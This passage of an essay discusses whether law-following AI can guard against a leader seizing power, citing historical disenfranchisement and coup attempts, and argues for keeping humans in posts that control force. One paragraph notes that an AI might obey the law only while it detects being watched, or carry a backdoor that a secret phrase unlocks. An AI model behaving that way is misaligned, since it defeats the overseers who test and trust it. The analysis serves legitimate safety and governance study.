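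The soldiers in Seoul also stalled, which a law-following machine might not do. Some orders, such as guarding a gate, may be legal in themselves, and a machine would carry them out promptly. People who feel uneasy can walk slowly, ask for confirmation or misunderstand on purpose. This makes human staff less efficient in everyday work, but it is useful in the rare case when a president attacks parliament.

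A test before deployment also cannot prove that a system will behave the same way afterwards. The system may follow the law only while it detects that someone is watching, or it may contain a backdoor, such as one that switches off its limits when someone enters a secret phrase. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds the legal side of the proposal workable but doubts that current training methods can make obedience to the law last.

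Machines that always obeyed the law would protect voters only as well as the law did. They would have enforced the French law of 1850 that took the vote from about three million men, perhaps more strictly than the clerks of the time. In Louisiana after 1898, they might have graded Black men's literacy tests honestly, but they would still have collected the poll tax. A government with a large majority could rewrite the election law before it gave any illegal order.

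### Keeping people in key posts

A government could instead keep people in the posts that control force. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a complete ban on government AI agents would be wise, because the agents could improve public services, officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals may not limit their own use. Requiring human approval for particular acts, such as arresting a legislator or sending armed units into a city, would have much smaller drawbacks.

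How well officials can stop a leader by refusing to help him depends on how many people hold the posts he relies on. In Brazil, one of the three military commanders offered the president his troops. If a president needs all three, one refusal stops him, but if he needs only one, he can choose the most willing. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Parliament would also have to protect officials who refuse, since a president who can dismiss them within an hour can keep replacing them until somebody agrees.

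The people in these posts also need time and independent information. An officer who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour, using only what the same machine shows him, is not really deciding anything. Slowing decisions is easier in policing than in war, where an enemy may attack while a commander is checking an order. Parliaments could therefore keep strict human control over police and troops at home even if they allowed faster automated defenses at the border. They would also have to prevent a president from sending the border machines to the capital.
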